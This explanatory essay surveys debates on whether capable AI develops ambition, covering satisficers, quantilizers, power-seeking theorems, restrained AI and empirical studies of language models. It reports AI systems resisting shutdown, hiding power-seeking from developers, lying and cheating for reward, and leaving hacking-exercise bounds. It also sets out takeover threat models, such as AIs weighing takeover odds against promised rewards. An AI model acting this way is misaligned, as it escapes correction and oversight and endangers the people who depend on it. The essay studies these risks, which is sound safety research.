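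Finally, they imagine a huge international project that trains an AI on practice problems and penalises it for putting more effort into a problem than it needs, or for persisting when success would take too much effort. They predict that this would change the AI only superficially. It would talk and act like a lazy, easily satisfied person and would turn down some offers to build dangerous servants. But they doubt that its laziness would last once developers had pushed it to the point where it could cure cancer, or once it had begun to reflect on itself and change itself.

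Their reason is that "push the world in this direction" is a simpler and more stable structure for planning than "push a little, but not too much, and don't build anything that pushes harder, and don't try too hard to get the amount exactly right". They call this a recurring lesson of research on the problem and describe their stories about lazy people as simplified versions of it. They add that an agent with one satisfied preference and one unsatisfied preference is still unsatisfied overall. An agent might be content with its progress on ninety-nine matters and still take drastic action over the hundredth, so its laziness would have to cover everything it cares about.

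Much then depends on the claim about simplicity, which they state more than they defend. The claim is plausible for an agent designed from scratch. But a language model starts from human writing, in which people constantly do a reasonable amount and then stop, so it may learn the habit of stopping quite easily. Whether the habit would survive heavy training on difficult tasks is an empirical question, and they are right that nobody has shown it would.

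### Would a satisficer turn itself into a maximiser?

Armstrong gave an earlier and more formal version of the servant argument in a 2011 post, *Satisficers want to become maximisers*. His satisficer's goal is to expect at least nine paperclips, which it meets if, for example, it is 90% sure it has made ten. He compares two worlds that differ only in whether a particular agent maximises paperclips or satisfices. The maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected number of paperclips, while the satisficer sometimes makes one with a lower expected number. So the expected number is at least as high in the maximiser's world, unless other agents punish maximisers for being maximisers.

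A satisficer facing a complicated job can therefore rewrite itself as a maximiser and leave the maximiser to work out what to do. If the rewrite is simple, this is the easier way to get a good-enough result.

A commenter gave an example in which a satisficer can meet its target only by becoming a maximiser in advance. Sally the satisficer, who also wants an expected 9 paperclips, goes on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses them she gets 10. Sally would accept the 9 because 9 is good enough, so her expected total is halfway between 8 and 9, which is 8.5 and falls short. A maximiser would refuse the 9 and take the 10, so its expected total is halfway between 8 and 10, which is 9 and meets the target.

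Another commenter pointed out that Sally wouldn't need to rewrite herself if she chose a whole strategy in advance instead of judging each offer as it came. She would decide beforehand to refuse the 9. Armstrong took this to mean that a satisficer clever enough to plan ahead would often act like a maximiser already.

Several commenters thought the problem was Armstrong's definition of a satisficer. Suppose someone offers his satisficer a one-in-a-million chance of ten million paperclips. The expected number is ten, which is enough for the satisficer to accept, although it will almost certainly end up with none. One could instead design an agent that values each of the first nine paperclips and no others. It would reject the gamble and make nine paperclips. This agent seems much more sensible, but it is a maximiser with a ceiling on its score, and it still has a reason to keep increasing the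 certainty that it has made nine. It could end up like Bostrom's machine, which gathers resources to recount its paperclips. Armstrong and his main critic eventually agreed on how each design would behave and disagreed only about which one should be called a satisficer.

His argument shows that a satisficer will accept becoming a maximiser as one of its options, but not that it will prefer that option. If the threshold is 0.9, plan A is good enough at 0.95, and the agent has no need to rewrite anything. One commenter added that a satisficer might avoid trying to take over the world, because people would resist and it might lose, whereas they would probably grant a modest request.

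A satisficer is mild on easy tasks but may act much like a maximiser on hard ones, which are the tasks for which people would most want a superhuman reasoner. If ordinary work on a problem succeeds with probability 0.3, a satisficer with a threshold of 0.9 has to reject it and look for a plan more likely to succeed. The plans that reach 0.9 may all involve large resources or a more powerful successor. Designers could lower the threshold to 0.3, but the agent would then accept plans that fail most of the time.

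Other commenters worried less about a satisficer rewriting itself than about it building a helper to gather resources. The helper might keep going, unsupervised, after the satisficer had everything it wanted. Even a helper that wasn't a maximiser could do enormous damage if, for example, it made paperclips and copied itself. Armstrong agreed that it would be very tricky to program an agent never to become or release such a thing.

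If human developers find it hard to give an AI exactly the goals they intend, a lazy agent that builds a helper may find it just as hard. A powerful helper with the wrong goals could ruin the task or destroy the agent, so a careful agent would count this risk against plan C. The difficulty is smaller if the agent can copy itself and remove whatever makes it stop, and a satisficer needs only a good chance that the helper will do as intended. Still, the servant argument is weaker than it looks when it assumes that an agent could easily build a servant it could trust.

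### Choosing at random from the better actions

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed a different kind of mild agent, the *quantilizer*, in a paper for a 2016 workshop. The abstract, which MIRI published in *New paper* (2015), describes a hypothetical maximiser built to win money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. Its goal left out something its designers cared about, and a maximiser will sacrifice anything its goal leaves out.

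A quantilizer starts with an ordinary range of actions, such as the trades that humans make and how often they make them. It ranks these actions by how well it expects them to serve its goal, then picks at random from the best fraction, called *q*. If *q* = 0.01, it picks from the best 1%. Within that fraction, actions that are more common among human traders remain more likely. Human traders hardly ever crash the market, so the quantilizer will hardly ever do so either, even though avoiding crashes isn't part of its goal.

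A quantilizer's expected harm is guaranteed to be at most 1/*q* times the expected harm from the ordinary range of actions. For example, if one of a million ordinary actions would cause a disaster, picking among them at random carries a one-in-a-million risk. A quantilizer with *q* = 1% picks at random from the best 10,000. At worst, the disastrous action is among them, and the risk rises to one in 10,000, which is 1/*q*, or 100, times the original risk. The designers don't need to know which action is disastrous, which is a great advantage over a penalty that covers only what its designers thought of.

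The guarantee applies to a single decision. If an agent makes 10,000 decisions, each with a risk of disaster of up to one in 10,000, the bounds add up to 100%, so the guarantee no longer limits the total risk. If each decision independently carried the full one-in-10,000 risk, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 63%. For a person making the same 10,000 ordinary decisions, the chance would be about 1%.

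A commenter on *Laziness in AI* described how harmless-looking steps could add up. If building a bomb takes ten steps, and each action the agent takes has a 0.1% chance of being the next step, the agent will finish the bomb after 10,000 actions on average. The example assumes that nobody notices the half-built bomb, but an agent working for months without close supervision will take a great many actions.

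The designers could apply the method once to a whole project, rather than to each small decision. The quantilizer would then choose at random from the best 1% of the projects that people might undertake, and the bound would cover everything in the project. This suits tasks that people already do fairly well. It would help much less with curing cancer if only one ordinary project in ten billion would succeed. A good chance of choosing such a project would require a *q* of about one in ten billion. The guarantee would then allow a risk ten billion times the ordinary one, which rules nothing out if the ordinary risk is one in a million.

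A quantilizer can avoid the problem raised by the servant argument. If the people whose actions it draws on almost never build powerful, unsupervised agents, it will almost never build one either, even when doing so would be convenient. But this guarantee gives little protection in a company whose engineers start new AI agents all day, because launching another one is normal there.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

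Plan B appealed to an agent with a very small goal, and would have appealed to agents with many other goals too. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalized this suspicion in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* to settle whether people fear power-seeking machines only because they imagine that machines are like people.

In a small decision tree, for example, a robot can switch itself off, or it can stay on and go to either the library or the workshop, where it will remain. One of these three outcomes is worth 10 to it, one is worth 5 and one is worth nothing, but we don't know which is which, so there are six possible arrangements. A maximiser stays on in four and switches itself off in the two where being off is worth 10.

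*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the result to agents that don't maximise, including satisficers, and works through a choice with this same structure. In the table, the satisficer chooses at random among the outcomes worth at least 3 to it, and the minimiser always picks the outcome worth least to it.

| Library | Workshop | Off | Maximiser's chance of staying on | Satisficer's chance of staying on | Minimiser's chance of staying on |
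|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Averaged over the six arrangements, each of the three agents stays on with probability two-thirds, so satisficing does not remove the tendency to avoid being switched off in this example. A robot that picked one of the three outcomes at random would also stay on two-thirds of the time. The tendency comes from the fact that two of the three outcomes leave the robot on, not from how hard the robot tries.

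Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They measure it by averaging how well an agent could do, if it always acted perfectly, across many possible *reward functions*, each of which assigns a number to every state of the world. They leave out the reward for the agent's current state, which it can't control, and adjust for how much it discounts the future. If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the robot has a power of 1/2 when it is off, because that is the average of one such number. When it is on and can still choose between two rooms, its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

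Their theorems cover much more complicated environments. If going right gives an agent a copy of every possibility it would have on the left, plus some others, then going right is optimal for more reward functions than going left. Being off usually counts as a single state that the agent can never leave, so avoiding it is optimal for most reward functions. "Most" means that if we take any reward function and swap the numbers between the states in every possible way, the action with more possibilities is optimal for at least as many of the resulting versions as the other action is. The theorems assume a finite number of states and an agent that always acts optimally for its reward function. Turner and colleagues leave connecting this to the systems that developers actually train for later work.

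Thorstad thinks very little follows for those systems. He distinguishes three claims: that power would help with many goals, that agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to take control from humanity permanently. The argument for catastrophe depends on the third. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but Thorstad finds no extended argument for this in their paper. They also use "power" to mean a good position for achieving one's goals, whatever those are, and an agent could want that in order to save the whales.

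He also tests the counting with an imaginary place called Dreamland. Designers replace the single off state with a large network of harmless states, such as different ways of counting sheep, which the agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. A defender of the argument could accept this, but then developers have an easy remedy for agents that resist being switched off. Or the defender could say that a clever agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are much alike and value them equally. This is surely right, but it gives up the state-counting that the original conclusion depended on. The robot's designers could likewise add off states by letting it choose one of ten colours for its off light. If each colour counted as a separate outcome, there would be ten ways to be off and only two to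 be on.

Thorstad's other objection concerns swapping the rewards. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If someone swapped the two numbers, he would be a robber, and the same swap could be made with many other crimes. It doesn't follow that he was lucky to turn out as he did, because his upbringing didn't produce his values at random. Training doesn't produce an AI system's values at random either. Thorstad expects that a superintelligent system would need far less than perfect training to learn that switching itself off is better than disempowering humanity.

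This seems right as a criticism of the theorems, which can't replace evidence about training, but it is less convincing as reassurance. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. When he asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up its research, it refused and gave good moral reasons. The answer shows that the model understood what was wrong with the plan, but, like Dung's paperclip machine, it could have understood this without caring.

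Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reaches a conclusion between these positions. He assumes that an agent maximises expected value and that we know nothing about its final goals, except that it isn't indifferent to everything. He defines an agent as having more power when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for the possible outcomes. He proves that if one choice lets the agent do everything another would, and more, the agent is more likely than not to choose the first. For example, an agent that survives can still do nothing, as a destroyed agent would, but it can also act. If the wider range extends the narrower one in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it and may be willing to run some risk to get it.

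Most real choices involve trade-offs, and Tarsney shows that we can't then always predict what an agent will do from how much power each option gives it. In one example, there are four possible outcomes. A veto lets the agent rule out one and leaves the others at a probability of 1/3 each. A boost lets it raise one to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is easy to please, and would mind only one of the outcomes, is certain of a good result with the veto but has a 5/6 chance with the boost. An agent that is hard to please, and wants only one of them, has a 1/3 chance with the veto and a 1/2 chance with the boost. The first agent therefore chooses the veto and the second chooses the boost, so nobody can say which option gives more power without knowing the agent's goals.

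An agent that is easy to please therefore has reason to want a different kind of power. It may care little about reaching the best outcome but a lot about preventing a few bad ones. If one of those is being switched off halfway through its task, it could still resist shutdown.

Tarsney thinks his results predict more when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, because the ability to bring about almost anything is attractive under almost any goal. They predict much less in a world of many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and rules out things such as a quiet life. He also notes that one agent's power needn't reduce another's. For example, if several friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept any topping another suggested, they all have complete power over the pizza. He doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random.

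He allows that even near-absolute power may not tempt an agent that can expect a very good result without it. Two proposals for mild agents try to use this, one by limiting what an agent cares about and the other by giving it what it wants.

### Restrained AI

Supporters of *restrained AI* want agents that have no *scope-sensitive* goals, either as final goals or as means to other goals. A goal is scope-sensitive if achieving more always counts as doing better, as with maximising profit or making as many paperclips as possible. Finding a cure for cancer and preventing a war are not scope-sensitive, because the agent can complete them.

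Supporters of restrained agents argue mainly that an AI can do what its owner wants and still be a disaster for everyone else. If the first superhuman system faithfully served one company or politician, that owner's values might determine the future permanently. Even a well-meaning owner might overlook something important. In a world of restrained agents, technical progress would probably be slower, but no agent would gain much by taking over, and people could keep debating and changing their values. Supporters add that customers might not mind the restraint, since few have goals that require control of the world.

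A single unrestrained agent might easily dominate a world of restrained ones. Supporters of restraint answer that if the restrained agents came first and strongly objected to being dominated, they could act together to stop the unrestrained one. This may work, but the restrained agents would have to defend themselves energetically without using defence as a reason to gather unlimited power.

It is also hard to say which goals count as restrained. Earning exactly 10^100 dollars is a limited goal, but no agent could come near it without taking over the economy. Limited tasks can also combine into an unlimited one. One agent could write a plan for maximising profits and another could carry it out, just as a predictor without goals can become part of a profit-seeking program.

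The servant argument depends on the same weakness. An agent that wanted only to cure cancer might build a tireless research system, hand over the work and stop. Its own action would be limited, but it might leave behind a system with no limits. Restraint would have to cover everything an agent builds or sets in motion, as well as what it pursues itself. This broader restraint would answer the servant argument, but mostly by definition, because designers would still have to find a way to make agents that follow such a rule. Supporters admit that the main technical problem is preventing restrained agents from seeking resources as a means to their goals.

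### Giving an AI what it cheaply wants

Other researchers consider agents whose training has already gone somewhat wrong. For example, reinforcement learning might lead a system to value a high score for its own sake, which developers didn't intend but can provide with almost no resources. These researchers propose that developers find out which unintended preferences take few resources to satisfy, and satisfy them as long as they don't catch the AI undermining human control. They compare such preferences to hunger, which doesn't make anyone a bad person but can lead people to steal if they have no honest way to get food.

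Suppose a successful takeover would give an AI its most preferred result, worth 1 to it, and a failed takeover is worth 0. If it expects only 0.10 from cooperating, it will attempt a takeover whenever it thinks the chance of success is above 10%. If its developers promise to make cooperation worth 0.95 and it believes them, the chance has to be above 95%. But if it thinks there is a 40% chance that they will break their promise and leave it with nothing, cooperating is worth only 0.57, and it will attempt a takeover that has a 60% chance of success.

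This proposal answers the servant argument better than restraint does. A merely lazy agent loses nothing by building a helper that works harder than it does, so a small saving in effort is enough to persuade it. An agent with a generous reward could lose that reward if anyone found the helper. If the helper would save it effort worth 0.02 and the reward is worth 1, a chance of discovery above 2% is enough to deter it. But this depends on developers being able to detect what the agent builds, and an agent much cleverer than they are might reduce the chance of discovery almost to zero. Supporters of the proposal accept this and don't expect it to control an AI vastly more powerful than humanity. They hope it will make earlier systems more willing to help with safety research.

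The method could also make an AI less useful. If an AI keeps working after its program has failed the same test ten times because it wants a high score, it may give up once it already has that score. Developers could offer a small bonus for good work, or train the AI to work as hard as it did before. But enough of that training might make the AI dissatisfied with the easy reward, and the developers would again be pushing a lazy system to try harder, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect.

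A mixture of preferences would be more dangerous. An AI's behaviour might depend 90% on wanting a high score and 10% on wanting long-term power. While it is pursuing a higher score, its desire for power has little effect. Once the developers give it all the score it wants, only the desire for power is left unsatisfied and may govern most of what the AI does, although the AI could still lose its score if anyone caught it seeking power. If the remaining 10% were instead a wish to be helpful and honest, satisfying its desire for score could make the AI much better. The developers would need to know which of these two systems they had before satisfying any of its preferences, and an AI that wanted power would have good reason not to tell them.

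## Language models that reason well and seem to want little

Language models are the best evidence so far that a system can reason well and still lack ambition, since most proposals for mild agents concern machines that nobody has built. A mathematician can give a current model a problem that would take her a week, and it may work for an hour, produce a proof and stop. It doesn't ask for more computers in case the next problem is harder. A model will usually fix a bug when a programmer asks it to, and if he changes his mind halfway and asks for a poem, it leaves the bug and writes the poem. If skill at planning always led to large aims, systems that plan this well should be showing clearer signs of them.

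A chatbot doesn't run between messages, so even an ambitious one would be silent then, and this part of its calm is not evidence about its disposition. Its behaviour while running is better evidence. In a long conversation, a model has many chances to recruit the user for some project of its own, and it mostly just answers. Agents that work for hours with tools have even more chances, so their behaviour should count for more than a chatbot's.

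### Drexler's comparison with evolution

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks we should have expected models like these. In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025), he notes that every intelligent creature we know of evolved. Animals that failed to keep themselves alive left no descendants, so animals' whole minds developed to serve survival and reproduction. AI developers instead adjust a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce its errors on tasks, and they keep whichever designs, datasets and training methods give useful results. This process doesn't reward a model for staying in operation.

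Drexler concludes that training of this kind produces no basic drive to survive or gather resources. It produces what he calls *responsive agency*, in which a system applies its intelligence when someone gives it a task or a role. Unlike an animal, an AI system doesn't have to heal itself, reproduce or act without waiting for instructions, because people can repair it, copy it and start it when they need it. Often there is no single entity that could have a drive. One application may call on dozens of models for a few seconds each, and a fleet of machines can pool what it learns, so the knowledge outlasts any particular machine.

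Drexler accepts the argument for instrumental convergence but stresses that it applies only to a system that acts on final goals, and not to one that merely reasons about them. A model doesn't meet that condition by explaining why a paperclip machine would resist shutdown. He also allows that AI systems can acquire goals in two ways. Language models can pick up a wish for survival or power from human writing and act on it when something in their situation prompts them to. Reinforcement learning, some designs and the pursuit of profit can also produce agents with goals. Drexler calls this *contingent agency* because it depends on developers' choices, which could be different. Even then, he says, a program that has learned to win a game hasn't learned to want to play it often, or at all.

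In January 2026 Drexler revised the essay and gave it a less dramatic title, *The Resource Frame*. The new version states explicitly that AI systems can and do behave in goal-directed ways, which the first version had also acknowledged. He argues that people who think capability brings dangerous agency bear the heavier burden of proof, because they have to show that it does so in every sufficiently capable system, while he has to show only that some capable designs stay under control. This is a good answer to the claim that ambition is inevitable, but it leaves open which designs companies will choose.

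The argument is weakest where it moves from what training rewards to what a system ends up wanting. Developers may never reward survival directly, but an agent that lets someone interrupt it halfway through a ten-hour task earns nothing for the task. After enough training, it might learn to avoid interruptions. Drexler could answer that this is contingent agency and that developers can also reward agents for stopping when told. They can, but the argument about evolution doesn't show that they will, or that the agents will keep stopping when told.

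Drexler expects the main danger to come from AI systems that please people too well. He compares training to the breeding of domestic animals, which people selected for usefulness and docility, often making them less fit for life in the wild. AI systems selected for pleasing people might do harm much as social media feeds have, by holding people's attention while weakening their judgement.

### Byrnes on niceness learned by imitation

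Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, agrees that today's models are mostly what they seem. In *Foom & Doom 2* he calls it implausible that their niceness is merely a front for scheming. He thinks the niceness comes from imitation, because the first stage of training makes a model more likely to produce the words that people wrote in similar contexts.

People don't learn this way. In Byrnes's example, someone who sees Ahmed queue and get an ice cream learns that queueing leads to ice cream, but she will join the queue only if she wants ice cream or wants to do as others do. A language model can copy people without any such desire. People who write kindly are usually not plotting against their readers, so a model that copies their writing tends to copy niceness that lasts.

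Byrnes estimates that imitation accounts for about 99% of a current model's skill, and illustrates this with partly made-up figures for a difficult proof. Before any training, the model has a 1 in 10^50 chance of writing the proof. Learning to predict text raises the chance to 0.1%, training on ratings raises it to 1%, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers raises it to 30%. The chance doubles about 164 times in total, and about 156 of those doublings, or 95%, come from learning to predict text. This is slightly below his estimate but supports his point that imitation accounts for most of the skill. But a mathematician using the model would mostly notice the last stage, which takes it from one success in a hundred to nearly one in three.

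Byrnes worries most about the same stage. He divides a model's behaviour into niceness that lasts, niceness that would turn into betrayal given a good opportunity, and behaviour that is grumpy or incoherent. Training on ratings removes most of the grumpiness and incoherence, but it can't favour lasting niceness over the treacherous kind because raters can't tell the two apart. Their proportions therefore stay roughly as they were after imitation training. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems rewards whatever succeeds, including lying and cheating that the scorer misses, and Byrnes expects it to enlarge the treacherous share. He thinks better scorers would reduce this effect but doesn't know whether they could remove it. His evidence that it has already begun consists partly of reports by heavy users that newer reasoning models lie and cheat more than their predecessors. These reports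 are suggestive but far from a measurement.

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes argues that AI systems couldn't far exceed human ability by copying people. They would have to choose actions for their consequences, and he thinks algorithms that do this are ruthless unless their designers find a way to prevent it. Such a system can turn "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying". He expects superintelligence to come from a new kind of AI, but he thinks a language model that somehow reached it would have become ruthless on the way.

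Byrnes asks readers to imagine sealing millions of language models in a box with a virtual world and opening it thousands of years later. Human beings in a similar position invented writing, science and industry without a teacher. To do the same, the models would need some way of deciding which new ideas to keep. Byrnes thinks they would have to choose ideas by whether they worked, so the influence of human writing would fade over the centuries.

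A commenter objected that people also invent things by pursuing consequences, yet social instincts keep most of them from being ruthless. Models that began by imitating people might keep something like those instincts. Byrnes replied that a language model can imitate Joe today, and Joe after a month of studying a new branch of mathematics, but not the general process by which Joe learns. That reply is about what language models can do, and it leaves open whether a model that did learn as Joe does would still be as decent as Joe.

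Drexler and Byrnes therefore draw almost opposite lessons from imitation. Drexler thinks that imitating people might give a system a desire for survival and power that it would otherwise lack, while Byrnes thinks that imitation is why the system isn't ruthless. Both could be right, since people's writing expresses friendship as well as the desire for power. They differ more seriously about reinforcement learning. Drexler considers it one avoidable source of unwanted goals, but Byrnes thinks that demand for machines that can found companies and invent new sciences will push developers towards it, or towards something worse.

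### How human-like a safe system has to be

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training will give AI systems a messy mix of strange drives, that the world such a system would like best would be worthless to us, and that a superintelligent system would get that world. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, examined this argument in a December 2025 talk. He finds it plausible that training will produce strange drives, but notes that models learn human concepts from human text and that developers have found it fairly easy to make decent assistants out of them.

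He rejects the assumption that a safe AI must have motives we would trust in a dictator of the universe. Few people would be safe in that role either. Developers are mostly trying to build systems that follow instructions safely, and such a system could have odd tastes. It might also refuse an order it found abhorrent, like a conscientious objector, as long as it didn't stop people from retraining it or shutting it down.

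Carlsmith compares this with programs that recognise images. Adding a suitable pattern of interference to a photograph of a gorilla can make such a program mistake it for a school bus, which no person would do. The program plainly doesn't see as we do, yet it handles most new photographs well. An AI with alien motives will likewise behave strangely in some situations. It would cause a catastrophe only if it behaved strangely in the situations that matter, and did so by seeking power. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares pass over both conditions. The essay behind the talk, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, limits his reassurance mainly to systems of intermediate ability, which he hopes will help people make later ones safe.

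One audience member pointed out that the image programs don't search. Two people who agree about nearly everything in daily life may still disagree badly once each has searched as hard as possible for the best possible world. Carlsmith accepted that intense search is a reason for fear. He hopes a system could treat certain actions as ruled out, just as an honest woman refuses to tell a lie even if refusing will lead her to tell five lies later. She isn't trying to minimise the number of lies in the world, so she has no quantity to push to an extreme. He admitted that a system pursuing a distant goal might still find a route that its prohibitions didn't quite cover.

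Carlsmith also thinks we should learn from what models haven't done. If alien motives lead to scheming, some models should by now have reasoned that they want a different world from the one people want and should therefore take over. By December 2025 researchers had seen models cheat for reward and show some attachment to survival, but he knew of none that had reasoned in this way. He said that this might change within six months, and that a scheming model would try to spoil this sort of evidence. The absence of such reasoning is therefore more reassuring about models too weak to hide it reliably than about their successors.

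### Has wanting grown with the length of tasks?

In 2023, language models were poor at long tasks and showed little sign of wanting, by which Soares meant steering towards an outcome despite obstacles. He wrote that for models to succeed at long tasks without wanting more in this sense would be a contradiction, or at least an extreme surprise. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has since measured large gains on long tasks. It measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's figures are about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. This is a more than 250-fold increase, although METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present set of tasks.

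If Soares's claim means only that an agent doing two days' worth of programming has to keep returning to the job, the record confirms it, but the user chose that job. It would be more worrying if agents able to work for longer also objected more to stopping, gathered access they didn't need, or carried an aim from one job into the next. No established chart tracks any of these from GPT-4 to the present, as METR's does for the length of tasks agents can complete.

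In the discussion of Soares's post *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, one critic gave a 70% chance that by December 2025 AI systems would write novels that judges preferred, at least half the time, to a random novel from an American bookshop. The critic was 85% confident that, if they did, a system as tool-like as GPT-4 could write them, but didn't know how to define "tool-like" in a way that Soares would accept. Another commenter replied that defining the term was almost the whole disagreement and would take substantial scientific progress.

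Some evidence points to an increase. Byrnes mentions complaints about reasoning models, and in several hacking exercises in 2026, agents went beyond the practice systems and reached real companies. But incidents also become more common when companies run more agents for longer and give them better tools, even if each agent's dispositions stay the same. We would also need to know what each agent was trying to do before blaming its wants.

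Even a clear rise in wanting would be hard to interpret, because developers changed several things at once. Between 2023 and 2026 they greatly expanded reinforcement learning, which teaches models to finish long tasks and might separately teach them to want reward. Wanting could therefore rise along with the ability to finish long tasks, even if the two had no special connection. Developers also trained models to accept correction, which could hide a rise in wanting or prevent one.

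A company could in principle distinguish between these explanations by training four models to similar general ability. Two would learn mostly by imitation and two mostly by reinforcement, and within each pair one would practise short tasks and the other long ones. Soares should expect more wanting in both models that practised long tasks. Byrnes should expect more ruthlessness in both models trained by reinforcement. Christiano, who thought models would want reward more as their general competence grew, should expect task length to make little difference. The model that learned long tasks by imitation would be the hardest to build, since hardly anyone has written down every step of a month's work.

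### Asking models for power in writing

Without a long record, researchers can still examine what particular models do. In *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, Hoscilowicz (2026) used InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 written scenarios meant to bring out behaviour such as avoiding shutdown, copying oneself, evading monitoring and breaking into systems. He ended each prompt with a short instruction either to put finishing the objective first and preserve the ability to act, or to be open, obey overrides and not deceive or resist shutdown. Another model, GPT-5.2, then judged whether each answer proposed or endorsed a power-seeking strategy.

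He tested the small and large versions of Qwen3, a family of models whose parameters anyone can download. The base models had only learned to predict text, the instruct models had also learned to follow instructions, and the thinking models had learned to reason at length. The table gives the percentage of usable answers that the judge counted as power-seeking.

| Qwen3 model | Ending that favours power-seeking | Ending that forbids it |
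|---|---|---|
| Small, base | 65.91 | 23.53 |
| Small, instruct | 71.83 | 4.23 |
| Small, thinking | 81.69 | 9.86 |
| Large, base | 60.00 | 25.35 |
| Large, instruct | 81.69 | 2.82 |
| Large, thinking | 73.24 | 4.23 |

A sentence or two at the end of a prompt lowered the large instruct model's rate from 81.69% to 2.82%. Part of the fall came from refusals, which rose from 12.68% to 19.72%. The base models responded least to the second ending, probably because they are worse at following instructions. Under that ending, the larger instruct and thinking models had slightly lower rates than the smaller ones. For the instruct models, however, the difference is a single answer, and Hoscilowicz warns against reading anything into gaps of a few percentage points.

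These results fit Christiano's 2023 view that users can change what a model "wants" by changing the prompt. A system with a fixed desire for power should be harder to talk out of it. But the models only wrote answers, and a model that really wanted power would have good reason to write an obedient answer when the prompt demanded obedience. The study also compares the two endings only with each other, so it doesn't show how often the models would choose power-seeking strategies with a neutral prompt.

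Hoscilowicz concludes that if developers can steer a downloadable model towards obedience with one sentence, someone else can use a different sentence to make it more likely to resist shutdown. A model with no ambition of its own can therefore still take on any ambition its user gives it.

### Stable preferences

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for preferences that stay consistent from one question to the next. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and repeatedly asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. The models had to answer A or B, and the researchers swapped the order of the options to cancel out any bias toward the first.

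They then tried to explain each model's choices with a single scale. Each outcome *x* has an average value μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), which allows for wavering, and the probability that the model prefers *x* to *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) ),

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If *x* averages 1, *y* averages 0 and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time. The better such a scale predicts choices the researchers didn't use to construct it, the more coherent the preferences are.

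Larger and more capable models had more coherent preferences. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples were circular, meaning that the model preferred the first outcome to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. When models could answer in their own words, for example when asked which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest picked the option highest on their scale more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models have acquired value systems. Some of these values are ugly. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

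They also labelled the outcomes by how much power each would give an AI. More capable models tended to be more strongly opposed to gaining power by coercion, though a few capable ones were not. A moderate preference for non-coercive power appeared across the models and did not change with capability. In another test, larger models were more averse to futures in which their strongest preferences had been reversed. This resembles the tendency to preserve one's goals, which is one of Omohundro's basic drives, but the researchers say it doesn't show that current models actively resist such changes.

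Ambition requires more than a ranking of outcomes. Someone can firmly prefer a world without malaria and never give any time or money towards it. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) examines this difference in seven newer models. Their rankings predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices held back for checking, so the preferences were again coherent. But the study reports a gap between these preferences and the models' behaviour when a preferred outcome was meant to serve as an incentive.

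*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) complicates this. It finds that preferences become stronger and more coherent with capability, even when researchers infer them from what models choose to do. It also cites work in which models' behaviour often diverged from the values they reported. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) questions whether a model has a single set of values, arguing that the setting in which people use it reshapes its values. Together these studies make it hard to maintain that models have no preferences, but it is much less clear whether a model will work for what it prefers when nobody has asked it to.

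### Wrong goals and incoherent mistakes

If a model had an ambition that its developers didn't intend, its mistakes might show it, since they would tend to serve the same end. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked how far models' mistakes are consistent in this way. They gave models the same question at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

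Bias is the consistent part of a model's error. If the right answer is C and a model always chooses B, its error is all bias. If it chooses A, B and D about equally often, much of its error is variance. The researchers call variance's share of the total error *error-incoherence*. This share can rise while a model improves. An older model might have an error of 0.20, of which 0.05 is variance, or 25%. A newer one might have an error of 0.08, of which 0.04 is variance, or 50%, even though its answers are better and less scattered.

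Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors were. Harder questions need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared short and long attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate as the short ones, but their errors were considerably more incoherent. When the researchers repeatedly asked Sonnet 4 the same open question about being disconnected, it gave a different answer nearly every time. A model with a settled wish to stay in operation might have answered more consistently, unless it was hiding the wish.

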